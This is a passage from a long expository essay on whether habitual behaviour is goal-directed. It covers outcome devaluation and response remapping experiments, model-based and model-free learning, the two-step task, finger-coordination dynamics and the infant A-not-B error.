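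Finally, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues compared behaviour with liking and found that people who still rated the devalued reward relatively highly tended to adjust their behaviour less. The correlation was 0.32 in their own data, 0.20 in Pool and colleagues' data and 0.28 in Gera and colleagues'. In Pool and colleagues' study, filling up on one snack also seems to have reduced some people's appetite for the other. Someone who no longer wants either snack has no reason to press more for one of them, so her behaviour will look habitual even if she is responding to what she wants.

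This is a good reason to doubt that two-thirds of people form a habit in a day, but it does not show that they were all pursuing the snack. The correlations are modest, so most of the variation between people comes from something else. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues had also predicted a single group of goal-directed people, and had to reinterpret the result when the program found two groups. They did not test a comparison group with snacks, so the difference between their results and the earlier ones could have other causes. For example, a message about losing money may make people think harder than a full stomach does.

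Vázquez-Millán and colleagues believe that people can override a habit when they have time to think. Their participants could take as long as they liked before pressing, so the test might not have revealed a habit even if three days of practice had created one.

### Half a second to respond

Hardwick and colleagues (2019) devised a test that leaves people too little time to correct themselves. Participants learned to press a different key for each of four symbols. Some practised only until they knew the keys, while others did 4,000 trials over four days. The experimenters then swapped the correct keys for two of the symbols, and participants learned the new arrangement. This kind of procedure is called response remapping.

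In the test, participants heard four evenly spaced tones and had to press a key on the fourth, whether or not they were ready. The symbol could appear at any point before that tone, and the later it appeared, the less time they had before responding. The experimenters could therefore control how long people had to prepare, instead of letting careful people take longer.

The method assumes that a practised response becomes ready sooner than a new one. Someone who has to act after the old response is ready, but before the new one is, should press the old key. As expected, Hardwick and colleagues found that when people had between 0.3 and 0.6 seconds to prepare, those with four days of practice were more likely to press the old key than those with little practice. With more time, the difference disappeared.

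Several groups have repeated the finding that people press the old key more often when hurried. Luque and colleagues (2020) measured how much longer people took to respond when a change in a reward's value meant they had to press a different key. This delay grew with practice, but only under time pressure. In *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits*, people switched between two sets of responses, one of which they had practised more. The extra practice biased them towards the more familiar responses when they answered after roughly half a second to a second, but the bias had largely gone by two and a half to three seconds.

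Hardwick's result is the clearest demonstration that a few days of practice can make people do something other than what they are trying to do. It does not meet the standard of an outcome devaluation test, however, because participants still wanted the same outcome and only chose the wrong means to it. Luque and colleagues did change the value of a reward, but they measured a delay before a correct response, not a mistake. Watson and colleagues discuss the possibility that someone retrieves the wrong belief about which response leads to which outcome. A hurried participant might briefly think that the old key was still correct. The speed of the errors makes this less likely, but does not rule it out.

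Remapping also differs from most devaluation tests in that it requires people to press another key, while the snack and money experiments required them not to press. Du and Haith (2025) argue that practice affects preparing a response more readily than it affects starting one. In their experiments, extra practice made people worse at holding back a response only when the response drew on something they had learned outside the laboratory, such as matching A with 1 and B with 2. Ceceli and colleagues (2020) likewise found that people had more trouble withholding a response when the signal to stop was green than when it was red, blue or purple. People have practised going on green for many years, which is much more practice than an experimenter can readily provide in three days.

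### Both tests after the same training

If time pressure reveals habits, it should reveal them in a devaluation test too. In *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026) gave two groups the same six days of training, then tested one by devaluation and the other by remapping. The final samples were small, with 29 people in the devaluation group and 28 in the remapping group.

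Participants played a character called Sam, who liked meeting people and being out in nature. When one of four coloured buildings appeared, they chose whether Sam should phone the organisation inside or cycle there. A correct choice earned points and a picture of either a face or a landscape. Each participant did 1,440 training trials, and by the end almost all their choices were correct.

On the seventh day, people in the devaluation group learned that Sam had become bored with either people or nature. They had to respond only to buildings that led to the other outcome, and would lose points for responding to the rest. People in the remapping group learned that two of the organisations had changed how they wanted Sam to contact them. Both groups responded in time with the last of three tones, which left them between 0.2 and 1.4 seconds to prepare. Neither group saw any outcomes.

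The remapping results resembled Hardwick's. With 0.2 to 0.5 seconds to prepare, participants were correct on 89% of trials with the original rule and 64% with the new one. Their use of the old responses to the changed buildings fell by 19 percentage points with 0.5 to 0.8 seconds to prepare, and by 28 points with 1.1 to 1.4 seconds, the longest preparation time.

In the devaluation test, people gave the practised response to buildings with an unwanted outcome slightly more often when they had longer to prepare. The response was about seven percentage points more common at 0.8 to 1.1 seconds than in the shortest window. Much of this increase came from two participants who did the opposite of what the instructions required. Without them, the difference was about three points, and it was no longer significant in the longest window.

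Participants held back on about 83% of these trials in the shortest window, and this figure hardly changed with more time. When they failed to hold back, they chose the practised response more often and the other one less often if they had more time, probably only because they had seen the building properly. The increase does not mean that extra time to think made people more habitual.

Rafei and colleagues then calculated a habit index to allow for the fact that people in a hurry sometimes fail to press at all. For the devaluation test, it is

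1 − (share of valued trials with a press − share of devalued trials with a press).

The index is zero for someone who always presses for the valued outcome and never for the devalued one, and one for someone who presses equally often for both. In the shortest window, people pressed on about 79% of valued trials and 17% of devalued trials, so the index was

1 − (0.79 − 0.17) = 0.38.

In the longest window it was slightly lower, at about 0.32. The equivalent index for remapping, which compares correct responses under the old rule with old responses to the changed buildings, fell from 0.50 to about 0.10. Rafei and colleagues conclude that people act less on habit in both tests when they have more time, but that the change is much larger in remapping.

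The conclusion about remapping is convincing, but the one about devaluation depends heavily on the index. In the longest window, people pressed on about 84% of valued trials and still pressed on about 17% of devalued trials. The index fell because they responded more often on valued trials, not because they made fewer slips. The reason for using an index is that a general reluctance to press in a hurry could have hidden some early slips. But the same numbers would appear if time pressure had no effect on habit and only made people miss some valued trials.

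### What people knew about the outcomes

Rafei and colleagues also asked participants which outcome went with each building. The average score dropped from 93% on the first day to 79% before the final test. The researchers corrected any mistakes before the test, but people who had made more of them still tended to have a higher habit index, at least when the analysis excluded two participants who had ignored the instructions. This fits another of De Houwer's doubts. A participant can earn every point by learning which button to press for each building, without remembering whether it leads to a face or a landscape. If she is unsure which buildings to avoid, she may respond to the wrong ones while trying to follow the instructions.

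Practice itself may make people forget the outcomes, and this may be part of how habits form. But someone who presses because she has forgotten what will happen is not acting on habit against her goal. She would have to know what will happen and press anyway. Rafei and colleagues also did not check whether participants had accepted that Sam was bored. Researchers can offer a rat the spoiled food to see whether it eats any, but they have no such check with pictures of landscapes.

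### What a single length of training cannot show

Everyone in Rafei and colleagues' study practised for six days, so the study cannot show that six days of practice caused the early errors. People with only a few minutes of practice might have made many of the same mistakes when they had a third of a second to respond.

The two-button task makes this problem worse. Suppose someone has time to recall the new rule on three trials in ten and guesses on the other seven. Half of her guesses will be wrong, so she will make errors on about 35% of trials, close to the figure for the changed buildings in the shortest window. Every error will count as the old response, because there is only one other button. She could do much better under the old rule because she knows it well. Her errors would then come from not having the new response ready, even if she had no particular tendency to make the old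 one. With four keys, as in Hardwick's experiment, a guess would land on the old key much less often.

Rafei and colleagues acknowledge both limitations. They also recruited the two groups separately instead of assigning people at random, and the tests differed in whether people had to withhold a response or make a different one. They recommend a study that varies the length of practice and combines both kinds of change with both kinds of response. Until someone does this, the best evidence that practice itself can make people act against their intentions comes from experiments like Hardwick's, which compared short and long training. The effect in those experiments lasted a fraction of a second and concerned which key to press, while participants wanted to press the correct key throughout.

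## Does a habit still serve a goal?

The professor walked to a door he knew builders had closed, and most habit researchers would say that the familiar path triggered his walk. Arie Kruglanski and Ewa Szumowska, the psychologists who gave this example, argue in *Habitual Behavior Is Goal-Driven* (2020) that habits have goals like any other behaviour. If they are right, Carruthers's coffee drinker has a goal when she grinds her beans, whether or not she thinks of it.

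### A different goal

Kruglanski and Szumowska argue that practised behaviour responds when its outcome becomes less valuable or less likely. They say it may respond more slowly, but only because people pay less attention to the results of routine actions. This could explain why a regular customer is slow to notice that a café has changed its coffee. The explanation is less convincing for overtrained rats that keep pressing a lever for devalued food, because the lever delivers no food during the test and so the rats have no result to overlook. Inattention would have to stop them from thinking of the food at all, which is close to what habit theorists say.

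When a behaviour persists although it clearly no longer serves its original goal, Kruglanski and Szumowska think it has become attached to a different one. As Discover reports, they explain the driver's wrong turn as a conflict between the goal she formed and a goal that the situation activates. They extend this explanation to the Stroop test, in which people name the colour of a printed word and have trouble when the word names a different colour. Psychologists usually attribute the trouble to an automatic tendency to read, but Kruglanski and Szumowska suggest that it comes from a "well-entrenched goal to read the word".

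In *Habits and Goals in Human Behavior*, Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) reply that nobody could refute such a theory, because however many goals researchers rule out, a critic can propose another. They are right about the claim that every habit has some goal, but a claim about one particular goal can be easy to test. Suppose the driver turns left on Saturday and finds the road closed just after the junction. She should look for another way to the office if the junction revived her goal of getting to work, but she has no reason to if it only triggered a left turn.

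The professor is a harder case for Kruglanski and Szumowska. In their view, as Wood and colleagues describe it, a leftover goal of using the old entrance overrode his goal of using the new one. But he presumably wanted to use either entrance only to get into the building. He gave up on the old one as soon as he reached it, and no other action could have satisfied a goal of using it, so attributing that goal to him predicts nothing that a habit of walking that way would not.

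Habit theorists can protect their own view in a similar way. Wood and colleagues say that many outcome devaluation experiments with people failed to show habits because participants had formed them but held them back. If so, flexible behaviour does not count against habits. A hidden goal can likewise explain inflexible behaviour, so both sides need evidence beyond the behaviour they disagree about.

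### Disagreements about words

Wood and colleagues define a habit as a response that a context triggers directly, without a goal, so the claim that habits are goal-driven is false by definition. In *Reasons to Remain Critical About the Literature on Habits*, De Houwer, Buabang, Moors and colleagues (2023) therefore ask how far habitual behaviour depends on stimulus-response associations and how far on representations of goals. Experiments can address this question only if "habitual" describes the behaviour, for example as something a person does often and in the same place, without specifying the mechanism behind it.

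The phrase "serve a goal" is also ambiguous. A woman who reaches for her seatbelt whenever she gets into a car is safer for doing so. Wood and colleagues would call her habit goal-aligned because it produces something she wants, but they deny that she activates a goal of safety each time, even unconsciously. Safety may well be the habit's function. Kruglanski and Szumowska's claim that psychologists need not postulate "purposeless behavior" does not contradict the view that habits are useful in this way.

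### Disagreements about what will happen

If a context triggers a habit directly, changing the context should disrupt the habit even when people want the outcome as much as before. Wood and colleagues describe a study of students with strong exercise habits who transferred to another university. Those who could exercise in a similar place, such as an indoor track, kept exercising whatever their intentions. Those whose setting changed did so only if they strongly intended to.

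A similar place might also make exercise easier, so an experiment with an arbitrary cue is more informative. Hungry participants practised choosing carrots when an abstract image appeared on a screen. Later they could choose between carrots and M&Ms. Those who had practised a lot chose carrots more often with the image present than without it. Wood and colleagues argue that such an image could hardly change what anyone wants to eat. That is plausible, but participants had learned in training that the image meant "choose carrots", so it might have reminded them of the task they had practised.

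A study of runners tested more directly whether a goal was involved in habitual running. Researchers flashed the name of a place where a participant usually ran, or one of the participant's stated reasons for running, too briefly to be noticed. Frequent runners recognised the words "running" and "jogging" faster after the places but not after the reasons. In occasional runners, the reasons did bring running to mind. This suggests that the link from place to running in frequent runners does not depend on those reasons. It could still depend on a goal they had not mentioned, and the study measured word recognition rather than whether people went running.

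The two theories should also differ in what they predict about tired people. In another study, people tired themselves mentally on some days by using their non-dominant hand for tasks such as answering the phone. On those days they acted on their habits more, including habits that worked against their goals. Wood and colleagues infer that tiredness weakens the pursuit of goals and leaves habits intact. Kruglanski and Szumowska could answer that a familiar goal takes less effort to pursue than a new one, so people fall back on it when they are tired.

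The two sides also disagree about the same data. In three studies by De Houwer and colleagues in 2018, participants learned to press a left or right key for pictures of fruit. They then learned that different responses would earn points, and they adjusted, even on items designed to bring out habits. Wood and colleagues obtained the reaction times and found that people were slower on those items. Their estimates imply a delay of about 0.2 seconds at first, which had almost disappeared after 36 trials. They think participants needed this time to suppress the old response. De Houwer and colleagues call the reanalysis misleading and say that a more detailed one supports the goal-directed account. The data are a poor basis for deciding between the two views because, as Wood and colleagues acknowledge, every participant had practised every item extensively. People might have been slower on the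 "habit" items because those items were harder.

### Fast but goal-directed

Much of this evidence depends on the assumption that pursuing a goal is slow and takes effort, so whatever people do quickly or when tired must be habit. Moors and her colleagues reject this assumption, arguing that a process can be fast and automatic even when it takes account of what an action will lead to and whether the person wants that outcome.

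"Automatic" covers several different properties. *Binary Theorizing Does Not Account for Action Control* (Hommel, 2019) cites eight listed by Moors and De Houwer: unintentional, uncontrollable, goal independent, autonomous, purely stimulus driven, unconscious, efficient and fast. A process can have some of these without the others. For example, a chess master might see a good move at a glance and still choose it because it wins a piece.

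Rafei and colleagues' devaluation test provides some support, because even hurried participants mostly held back from buildings with an unwanted outcome. But they had learned beforehand which outcome was unwanted, so they might have prepared a simple rule about each colour instead of thinking about outcomes during the test.

In an experiment Hommel describes, participants pressed a left or right key depending on the colour of a circle, which could appear on either side of the screen. A circle on the left normally produces brain activity that prepares the left hand, even if its colour calls for the right. This activity did not occur when participants saw the circle before they learned which colour went with which key. The response was automatic, but it occurred only in people who were ready to carry out a task. A goal can therefore set up a fast response in advance without guiding it as it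 happens. To support Moors's stronger claim, researchers would need to change the value of an outcome too late for people to prepare a new rule, and find that their fastest responses change anyway.

### Plans and stored values

Computer models of learning make the contrast between goals and habits more exact. A model-based agent, or planner, knows what each action leads to and what each result is now worth, and uses this to work out which action is best. A model-free agent keeps only a number for each action in each situation, and adjusts the number after every outcome:

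new value = old value + *α* × (reward − old value).

The learning rate, *α*, determines how far one experience moves the number. Suppose pressing a lever always brings food worth 10, the stored value starts at 0 and *α* is 0.1. The value is 1 after the first reward and 1.9 after the second. After *n* rewards it is

10 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ),

which gives 6.5 after 10 rewards and 9.95 after 50. Then the food becomes worthless. The planner knows that the lever produces this food and that the food is now worth nothing, so it values pressing at 0 straight away. The model-free agent has not yet pressed and received something worthless, so its number has not changed.

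| Rewards before the food lost its value | Planner's value at the first response afterwards | Stored value at the first response afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 6.5 |
| 50 | 0 | 9.95 |

From then on, each worthless press reduces the stored value by a tenth. That value falls below 5 after three presses in the first case and after seven in the second.

The model-free agent fails the devaluation test after both 10 and 50 rewards. Such a model can therefore explain why moderately trained rats pass the test and overtrained rats fail it only if it also includes a shift of control from planning to stored values. Modellers have proposed several mechanisms for this shift. In one that Wood and colleagues mention, the agent weighs the speed of using stored values against the accuracy of planning.

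A stored value is not a goal in the strict sense. The number 9.95 contains no information about whether the lever brings food, water or money, so the agent is not using a representation of a future state. But the number summarises how rewarding the action has been, so an action chosen this way will usually serve the agent's interests until circumstances change.

Some agents fall between these two. Momennejad and colleagues (2017) examined one that stores predictions about which states will follow, a method called the successor representation. For example, a driver might have stored the prediction that turning left at the junction leads to her office. If she learns that the office is closed for the day, she can combine this news with the stored prediction and drive on instead of turning. But if the road now leads somewhere else, she will still expect to reach the office until experience corrects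 her. She therefore passes the test of desire but, in the second case, acts on an outdated belief. In two experiments, Momennejad and colleagues found this pattern in people, who adjusted more easily to changes in reward than to changes in the sequence of events.

### Habits that store no values

Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019), in *Habits without Values*, object to treating habits as model-free learning. They propose that an action becomes habitual because the agent has taken it often, whatever it brought. In its simplest form, each time the agent takes the action,

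new strength = old strength + *α* × (1 − old strength),

while the strength of the alternatives declines. With *α* at 0.1, the strength is 0.65 after 10 presses and 0.995 after 50, and it would be the same if the food were worth 1 and not 10. Goals still matter in this model, because a separate goal-directed system chooses actions by their outcomes and so affects which ones the agent repeats.

After devaluation, an agent with stored values and one with value-free habits respond the same way at first. Once they start receiving the unwanted food, each lever press weakens the stored value but strengthens the value-free habit, which fades only if something makes the agent act differently. The usual outcome devaluation test, in which the lever delivers nothing, was not designed to detect this difference.

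Hommel doubts that the difference is as large as Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig suppose, because habit strength is itself a kind of value that helps an action win over its alternatives. But habit strength and stored value change in opposite directions after a disappointing outcome, so the two models predict different behaviour. The seatbelt habit slightly favours the value-free model. On almost every journey the belt does nothing the driver notices, so it is not obvious what reward would keep a stored value high.

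In a related chapter, Miller, Ludvig and colleagues claim that older theorists such as James, Thorndike and Hull also thought habits were the product of repetition. This is doubtful, at least for Hull. In *The Law of Recency*, Giesen and colleagues (2019) describe him as making habit strength depend directly on how often a response had earned a reward.

### Two choices and a rare transition

Many claims that people use both planning and stored values rest on the two-step task, which the neuroscientist Nathaniel Daw and colleagues introduced in 2011. A participant first chooses between two options, A and B. As *Active inference and the two-step task* explains, each option leads to one of two further states with a probability of 0.7 and to the other with a probability of 0.3. Suppose A usually leads to a yellow screen and B to a green one. On either screen, the participant makes a second choice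 and either wins or doesn't. The chances of winning change slowly, so she has to keep learning.

Now suppose she chooses A, gets the green screen, which rarely follows A, and wins. A model-free agent is more likely to choose A again, because A was followed by a reward. A planner is more likely to choose B, because B leads to the green screen more often.

| First choice led to | Result | Model-free agent | Planner |
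|---|---|---|---|
| The usual screen | Win | Tends to repeat it | Tends to repeat it |
| The usual screen | No win | Tends to switch | Tends to switch |
| The other screen | Win | Tends to repeat it | Tends to switch |
| The other screen | No win | Tends to switch | Tends to repeat it |

People usually show a mixture of the two patterns, which researchers took to mean that they use both methods at once. In *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, Feher da Silva and Hare (2020) propose instead that participants were planning with a mistaken idea of the task. For instance, someone who chooses A and then wins on the green screen might think that A now leads there. She chooses A again to get back to green, and a researcher counts her choice as model-free.

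To test this, Feher da Silva and Hare explained the task to people through a story, about either magic carpets or spaceships, that gave a reason for the rare transitions. *Model-free or muddled models in the two-stage task* (2018), an early presentation of the work, lists 21 participants for the carpets and 24 for the spaceships. People given these instructions chose mainly as planners would, with little or no sign of simple model-free learning. The researchers also found that simulated planners with a wrong model of the task produced the usual mixture, and that many human participants had misunderstood the task in important ways.

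The simulations matter more because they show that the mixture can appear without any model-free learning, though they do not show that earlier participants never used it. A good story might encourage people to plan as well as help them understand the task. In *Mouse tracking reveals structure knowledge in the absence of model-based choice*, Konovalov and Krajbich (2020) report that people can know how a task works without using that knowledge when they choose. They may have little reason to use it, since planning brought little extra reward in the original version of the task, according to *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control*. Researchers can also mistake model-free learning for planning. In *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results*, Feher da Silva and Hare (2018) showed that after small changes in the design, purely model-free agents can produce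 the pattern usually taken as evidence of planning.

The task is a poor measure of habit. The best choice keeps changing, so participants get little of the steady repetition that forms habits. Hommel also notes that studies comparing individuals have found no link between the strength of model-free learning and how readily people form habits. The finding that people mostly plan in this task is therefore weak evidence about the driver at her junction.

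### Several goals at once

Hommel thinks the whole division is a mistake, whether psychologists call the two sides will and habit, controlled and automatic, or model-based and model-free. His main objection to outcome devaluation is that it assumes a person has only one goal. Someone who has eaten her fill of popcorn has lost one reason to eat it, but she may still like its smell, its crunch, the company of other people eating it, or having something to do. This objection goes further than saying that experimenters sometimes pick the wrong goal, because on Hommel's view no single change could remove every goal an action serves.

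Hommel also asks why a cue should trigger one response and not another. A popcorn lover has bought popcorn, put it away in a cupboard, served it to friends and swept it off the table. If the sight of popcorn triggers practised responses even when she is full, it could trigger any of these. Yet in an experiment she eats it rather than tidying it up. Hommel takes this as a sign that her goals still constrain what she does. Wood and colleagues could answer that the cue is the whole setting, not just the popcorn, and that in a cinema she has mostly eaten it.

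His evidence from mistakes is harder to answer. In one version of the Stroop task, people press a key to report the colour a word is printed in. When they make an error, they press the key for the colour that the word names. Reading the word aloud is surely the more practised response, but people very rarely do it, so even their mistakes fit the goal of pressing keys.

Hommel's own theory, which he developed further in *GOALIATH*, treats goals as criteria for selecting actions. Someone reaching for coffee, for example, may favour actions that involve grasping, get her the cup, and are quick and easy. People store past actions together with their effects, and these stored actions compete automatically until the one that best meets the criteria is selected. Every action is therefore intentional, because goals set the criteria, and also automatic, because the competition runs without supervision.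 The selected action is a compromise, so it need not be very rational or coherent.

The driver's slip illustrates how this could work without a separate habit system. Suppose, using invented numbers, that turning left scores 1 for ease and 0 for leading to the shop, while driving straight on scores 0.4 and 1. If she gives both criteria a weight of 1, driving straight on wins by 1.4 to 1. If she is distracted and the weight on reaching the shop drops to 0.5, turning left wins by 1 to 0.9. Hommel would say that she turned left because it was quick and easy, and that practice mattered only because it made the turn quick and easy.

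He knows that critics will accuse him, as well as Kruglanski and Szumowska, of inventing a goal for everything, and he proposes tests. His theory would be in doubt if people said "red" on seeing the word "RED" when they had no task to do with reading or colours. But few habit theorists expect this either. Wood and colleagues say that a cue brings a response to mind and that people can stop themselves from acting on it. A better test would be whether people still prefer a practised action to an unpractised one that is just as quick and easy.

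Hommel's claim that all actions are intentional also depends on counting ease as a goal. Ease is a property of the action, not a future state the driver is trying to bring about. If she turned left because it was easy, her wish to reach the office does not explain the turn. On that point Hommel is closer to Wood than to Kruglanski and Szumowska, who think her goal was to get to work.

### Habits and goals that shape each other

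Wood thinks that habits and goals interact. Wood and Neal (2007) proposed that goals lead people to repeat actions until the actions become habits, and to enter places where cues will trigger those habits. They added that people infer goals from their habits. A woman who notices that she runs every morning may conclude that she cares about fitness and start to plan around it, so a goal that comes after a habit can still guide later actions.

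Han, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Habits and Goals in Synergy*, built a model in which each constrains the other. Their simulated robot has an "intention", a small set of numbers that its network turns into movements. For a habitual action, the robot draws these numbers from a distribution that takes no account of any goal. For a goal-directed action, it draws them from a second distribution that does. The robot looks for an intention that keeps the following sum small:

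error in predicting the wanted state + distance between the two distributions.

If both distributions have a standard deviation of 1 and their centres are *d* apart, the distance is *d*²/2 for each number in the intention. An intention one unit from the habit therefore carries a penalty of 0.5, and one three units away carries a penalty of 4.5. As a result, the robot departs far from its habits only when this brings it much closer to its goal. Because both kinds of action use the same network, the robot can also use skills it learned by habit when it pursues a new goal. This simulation shows that such an arrangement can work, but it does not show that people have it.

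In a theory by the neuroscientists Bernard Balleine and Amir Dezfouli, goals and habits operate at different levels of the same action. *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* gives the example of someone who often makes tea. Putting a teabag in the pot, adding hot water and pouring the tea have become a single unit for her, "make tea". Once she selects it, each step triggers the next.

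If the person selects the unit for its outcome, researchers can test the theory by varying when the outcome loses its value. The theory predicts that she will not make tea if her guest says before she starts that he would rather have coffee, but that she may still pour in the water if he says so once the teabag is in the pot.

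## How can behaviour be orderly without a goal that orders it?

On Balleine and Dezfouli's theory, someone who often makes tea has stored the order of the steps as a single practised unit. Other researchers think that much of the order in behaviour arises as people move, rather than being stored. They attribute it to the mechanics of people's bodies, what people can see and the layout of their surroundings. Some have built unusually exact models of human movement. These models explain the form of an action well, but most start from the assumption that the person is trying to do something.

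### An ant on a beach

In *The Psychology of Thinking*, Herbert Simon describes an ant walking home across a beach. It climbs a steep dune at an angle, goes round a pebble and stops to meet another ant. On paper its path looks irregular and hard to describe, and someone who didn't know what had made it might guess a skier on a rocky slope or a boat sailing between islands. But the ant can be quite simple. It has a rough sense of where home lies and deals with each obstacle when it gets there. Simon hypothesises that the complexity of the path mostly reflects the complexity of the beach.

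He suggests testing this with a machine about the ant's size, with similar senses and a few rules, such as climbing steep slopes at an angle and going round anything it can't climb. If the machine behaves like the ant, nobody needs to suppose that the ant planned its route.

The ant's home is still part of the explanation, however, because the beach explains the bends in the path but not where it ends. Simon says that another small creature with its home in the same place would follow a similar path. If someone moved the nest, the path would change even though the beach had not. The ant's walk is therefore goal-directed in the feedback sense, whether or not the ant represents its nest.

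Simon then makes the same claim about people, with two reservations. He limits it to thinking, and he counts most of what a person has stored in memory as part of her environment. He concedes a great deal with the second reservation, because if everything a woman has learned belongs to her environment, so do her habits and her knowledge of the way to the shop. A psychologist who explains her behaviour by either of them could agree with Simon. He also keeps goals in the explanation, writing that a person's behaviour reflects her surroundings "in the light of" her goals.

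### Two fingers speeding up

The psychologist Scott Kelso found a case that, unlike Simon's ant, researchers can measure. In his experiment, now a classroom exercise, a person moves both index fingers rhythmically, bending one while straightening the other, and then speeds up. At a certain speed, her fingers suddenly switch to bending and straightening together. If they start out moving together, they stay together at any speed, and slowing down after a switch does not bring the alternation back.

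Haken, Kelso and Bunz (1985), in *A Theoretical Model of Phase Transitions in Human Hand Movements*, described this with a single quantity, the relative phase *φ*, which is how far one finger is ahead of the other in its cycle. It is 0° when the fingers move in step and 180° when they alternate. In the model, *φ* behaves like a ball on a landscape whose height is

V(*φ*) = −*a* cos *φ* − *b* cos 2*φ*.

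The ball always rolls downhill, so a stable pattern lies at the bottom of a valley. Both *a* and *b* are positive, and the ratio *b*/*a* gets smaller as the fingers move faster.

To find out when alternation is stable, start with the slope of the landscape:

dV/d*φ* = *a* sin *φ* + 2*b* sin 2*φ*.

This is zero at both 0° and 180°, so the ball could rest at either. Whether each is a valley or a hilltop depends on how the slope changes there:

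d²V/d*φ*² = *a* cos *φ* + 4*b* cos 2*φ*.

At 0° this equals *a* + 4*b*, which is always positive, so moving in step is stable at every speed. At 180°, cos *φ* is −1 and cos 2*φ* is 1, which gives 4*b* − *a*. This is positive only while *b*/*a* is greater than ¼, so alternation is stable only above that ratio.

The table gives the height of the landscape for one ratio on each side of this threshold, with *a* set to 1.

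| Relative phase | Slow movement, *b*/*a* = 0.5 | Fast movement, *b*/*a* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 180° (alternating) | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 150° | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| 120° | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| 90° | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0° (in step) | −1.50 | −1.10 |

During slow movement, a ball at 180° would have to climb from 0.50 to 0.75 to escape. During fast movement, it is on top of a hill, and the slightest wobble sends it down to 0°. If the person then slows down, the valley at 180° comes back, but the ball stays in the deeper valley at 0°.

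This is less impressive than it looks, because Haken, Kelso and Bunz chose the equation to fit the switch. According to *Nonlinear Oscillators At Our Fingertips*, they wanted to find the ingredients a model needed to reproduce four basic features of the experiment. Fuchs and Kelso (2009), in *Movement Coordination*, say themselves that a model that only reproduces what went into it is not worth much. They put more weight on what the model predicts just before the switch. Near 180°, a small disturbance dies away in proportion to

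e^(−(4*b*/*a* − 1)*t*),

where *t* is time in suitable units. When *b*/*a* is 0.5, this is e^(−*t*). When *b*/*a* has dropped to 0.3, it is e^(−0.2*t*), so the fingers should take five times as long to recover from a nudge. The shallower valley should also let random variation grow. Kelso and his colleagues found both effects as people approached the switch. Fuchs and Kelso contrast this with the automatic gearbox of a car, which changes gear when it reaches a set speed and has no reason to become unsteady first. If people simply replaced one stored programme of movement with another, the switch should be more like a change of gear.

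The threshold of exactly ¼ belongs to a simplified model with a single equation. In *Beyond in-phase and anti-phase coordination in a model of joint action*, Avitabile, Słowiński and colleagues (2025) point out that this equation comes from a fuller model of two linked oscillators through approximations, including the assumption that amplitudes change slowly.

Fuchs and Kelso also argue against stored programmes by pointing out that anyone who can write with a hand can immediately write legibly, if untidily, with a foot. This is evidence against a fixed list of commands to the muscles of the hand, but not against goals, because the most obvious thing the two performances share is the letter the person is trying to write.

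### Trying to switch

Participants did not plan to start moving their fingers in step, but they did have a goal, which was to keep moving their fingers faster. Zaal, Bingham and Schmidt (2000) describe the usual instructions, which are to start by alternating, to speed up gradually and "not to resist the urge to switch patterns". The last instruction gave participants permission to abandon the pattern they started with.

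Kelso, Scholz and Schöner (1988), in *Dynamics Governs Switching Among Patterns of Coordination in Biological Movement*, studied what happens when people switch patterns on purpose. Four people started in one of the two patterns, keeping time with a metronome for ten cycles and without it for ten more. A tone then signalled them to switch immediately to the other pattern. They could switch in both directions, but the more stable pattern was harder to leave. Changing from moving in step to alternating took about twice as long as the reverse.

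To explain this, Kelso and colleagues added the person's intention to the equation:

d*φ*/d*t* = −*a* sin *φ* − 2*b* sin 2*φ* − *c* sin(*φ* − *ψ*).

Here *ψ* is the phase she intends and *c* is the strength of the intention. If she intends to alternate, the condition for stable alternation changes from 4*b* − *a* > 0 to

4*b* − *a* + *c* > 0.

In the fast example above, with *a* at 1 and *b* at 0.1, alternation becomes stable again once *c* exceeds 0.6. Someone who tries hard enough should therefore be able to keep alternating her fingers at a speed where they would otherwise switch. To get switching times of about the right length, Kelso and colleagues had to set *c* to 10, with *a* at 1 and *b* at 0.5. The model then took an average of 0.41 seconds to change to the in-step pattern and 0.85 seconds to change to alternation.

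In this version of the model, a goal in the strict sense helps to select the movement, and the coupling between the fingers affects how easily the person can carry it out. But the equation doesn't explain why she intends one phase rather than another. Kelso and colleagues took *ψ* from the instructions and deliberately left out the physiology of intention.

The same is true of research on practice. In *Evolution of Behavioral Attractors With Learning*, Zanone and Kelso (1992) had five people practise a required phase relation for five days and tracked which patterns were stable for them as they learned. Practice can add a valley to the landscape, which is one way to think of a new skill or habit, but the experimenters chose the pattern to practise.

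### Reaching for the wrong lid

An experimenter hides a toy under lid A several times, and each time a baby of about nine months uncovers it. The experimenter then hides the toy under lid B while the baby watches. After a few seconds' delay, many babies reach for A. The psychologist Jean Piaget, who discovered this "A-not-B error", thought that babies do not yet understand that an object exists independently of what they do with it. On his account, the baby wants the toy and has a mistaken belief about how to get it.

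In *The dynamics of embodiment*, Thelen, Schöner and colleagues (2001) think the error does not reveal any such belief. In their model, possible places to reach compete. Seeing the toy disappear under B gives B a strong advantage that soon fades, while earlier reaches give A a weaker but longer-lasting one.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that B's advantage starts at 1 and halves every two seconds, and that every earlier reach to A adds a lasting 0.1 to A. After four reaches to A, a baby who can reach immediately will choose B, by 1 to 0.4. After a three-second delay, B has fallen to about 0.35, so she will choose A. If she had reached to A only twice, A would be at 0.2 and she would still choose B. The error should therefore depend on the delay and on how often she has reached to A, although her understanding of objects is the same throughout.

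Linda Smith, Esther Thelen and colleagues reported two findings in 1999 that Piaget's account does not easily explain. Babies made the same error when there was no toy and the experimenter only drew attention to the lids, so the error does not require a false belief about a hidden object. They also made fewer errors if they sat during the A trials and stood during the B trials. Standing up gives a baby no new information about where anything is, but it could make her memory of reaching while seated less relevant.

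These findings are better evidence against Piaget's explanation than for the importance of the body. In *An embodied theory in search of a body*, Munakata, Sahni and Yerys (2001) question how embodied the model is. Its main components are a fading memory of the latest event and a more durable memory of past actions, and a modeller could give both to a system without arms. Munakata had already used a neural network to explain the error as a similar competition between two kinds of memory.

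Neither side denies that the baby has a goal. Thelen, Schöner and colleagues attribute the error to the ordinary processes of goal-directed action, which they say include planning and remembering. The baby is trying to get something but goes about it the wrong way, like the people who picked up the wrong key after the coloured covers had changed places.

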